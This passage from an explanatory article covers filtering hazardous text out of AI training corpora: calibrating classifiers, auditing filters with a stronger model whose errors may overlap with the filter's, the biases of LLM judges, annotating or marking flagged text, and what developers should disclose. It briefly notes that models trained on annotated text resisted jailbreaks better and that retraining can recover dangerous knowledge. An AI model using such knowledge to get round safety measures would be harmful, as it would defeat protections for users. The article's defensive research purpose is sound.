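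The same applies to groups within a corpus, such as dialects. Fitting a separate function for each group solves this but splits the hazardous examples among the groups, so some groups may have too few to fit one well. Multicalibration methods aim for accurate scores in many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Simpler methods may be good enough. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites recent tests in which Platt and temperature scaling were competitive with more complex methods that have theoretical guarantees.

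Recalibrating with a single increasing function helps a developer decide how far down the ranking to delete, but it doesn't change the ranking, so it can't correct the classifier's ranking errors. *Beyond ECE* (2026) and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) note that isotonic regression can even lose some information, because its steps can give the same score to documents that the classifier scored differently. Using a separate function for each group of documents can change the order of documents between groups, which may improve the ranking. To improve the ranking within a group, the developer needs a better classifier.

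### Auditing with a stronger model

A stronger model can read far more documents than people can. Suppose it reads 300,000 of the documents that the filter passed, recognises 80% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People then check the roughly 3,000 documents it flags. If none is hazardous, the 95% bound is

3 / (0.8 × 300,000) = 1 in 80,000

or 5,000 documents in 400 million. The same amount of human reading without the model gave a bound of 400,000. At the speed Essential AI measured for its 32-billion-parameter model, the machine's share of the work would take about 60 GPU-hours.

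The weak assumption is the 80%. A stronger model may do well on hazardous documents in general and badly on the ones the filter missed, especially if both learned from similar examples or follow the same definition of harm. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, the filter catches 800, and the auditor recognises 800. If their mistakes are independent, the auditor recognises 640 of the documents the filter caught and 160 of those it missed, so it measures the filter's recall correctly:

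640 / (640 + 160) = 80%

If they tend to overlook the same documents, the auditor might recognise 760 of the first group and only 40 of the second:

760 / (760 + 40) = 95%

The auditor is equally accurate overall in both cases, but in the second it makes the filter look much better than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' test of their blocklist carries this risk, because the same Llama model selected the blocklist's terms and labelled the web pages.

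Using an auditor model from a different developer than the filter's may reduce the overlap in their errors. A better check is to have experts write or select hazardous documents of the kinds a filter is likely to miss, then see how many the auditor recognises. People should also read some documents that neither model flagged.

Auditors also have biases. They may be stricter or more lenient than people, and changing the prompt can alter their verdicts. Minder and colleagues used a language model to judge the short comments that they added to training documents. After about 50 revisions of its prompt, the judge's agreement with human reviewers (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt, so a small difference between two audits may be due to chance.

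An audit should therefore include a test of the auditor. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items in different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The study first measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The confidence intervals allowed for uncertainty in the error rates and for similarities among pairs from the same paper. The study acknowledges that it did not test its assumption that error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews also apply to pairs of human reviews.

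### Keeping flagged text

A false positive does less harm if the developer doesn't delete the document. Minder and colleagues added moral reflections to flagged documents, using a language model guided by a written set of values to write them. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, while the annotated documents averaged about 1,000.

Under the cost rule, the threshold can be much lower when a false positive does less harm. Suppose missing a harmful document is 99 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, so the threshold for deletion is 1%. If adding an unnecessary comment does a twentieth as much harm as deleting a harmless document, and a miss is just as bad as before, the threshold for adding comments is about 0.05%.

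In Minder and colleagues' experiments, 3-billion-parameter models trained on annotated text resisted jailbreaks better than a model trained without the flagged documents. Writing the 51 million reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, over 20 times as many as running the classifier.

Annotation suits text that might teach a model bad attitudes. It is a poor substitute for deletion when the text contains a method for making a weapon, because the model can learn the method along with the annotation. The harm from a missed document then hardly matters to the choice, since annotating a flagged document doesn't prevent that harm either.

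An option that takes fewer resources is to put a marker in front of flagged text during training and omit the marker when people use the model. The model may then learn to produce such text mainly after the marker. A false positive would teach it to associate harmless text with the marker, which is probably less damaging than leaving the text out of training. But someone who can retrain the model could still recover any dangerous knowledge it has learned.

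Developers who remove text from a corpus can reverse their mistakes later if they keep the removed documents and their scores. Scores for 400 million documents take only about 1.6 gigabytes. For dangerous knowledge, both the scores and the removed text should stay private, because a ranked list would make the most hazardous pages easy to find.

### What outsiders need to know

To judge a filter, outsiders need measurements from the corpus on which the developer used it:

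- the definition of the class, who labelled the test documents, and how often the labellers agreed
- the threshold, whether it applies to sentences, chunks or whole documents, and what happens to flagged text
- the share of documents and of tokens removed, for each language and major source
- the number of flagged documents that people checked and the number that were truly in the class
- the same two numbers for each score band of the text that the filter kept, with the size of each band
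- the share of documents near the threshold that belong to the class, compared with their scores
- false positive rates for the dialects and groups that the filter might treat differently

The counts matter more than the percentages because outsiders can calculate confidence intervals from the counts. "No hazardous documents found" could describe a check of 30 documents or 300,000. Publishing these figures would not reveal a blocklist or a hazardous document, although a developer might withhold the exact threshold for weapons knowledge.

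The European Union's disclosure form for training data requires much less information and no error rates. However, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools at least once a year. This rule covers the moderation of users' posts, not the filtering of training data, but a similar rule for data filters would be an improvement.

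Such a rule would have to specify which measurements it requires. The Act doesn't define accuracy, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret it as precision and recall. Their ten-keyword filter had an accuracy of nearly 95% on the news comments, but only 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, and it missed two-thirds of the toxic ones.
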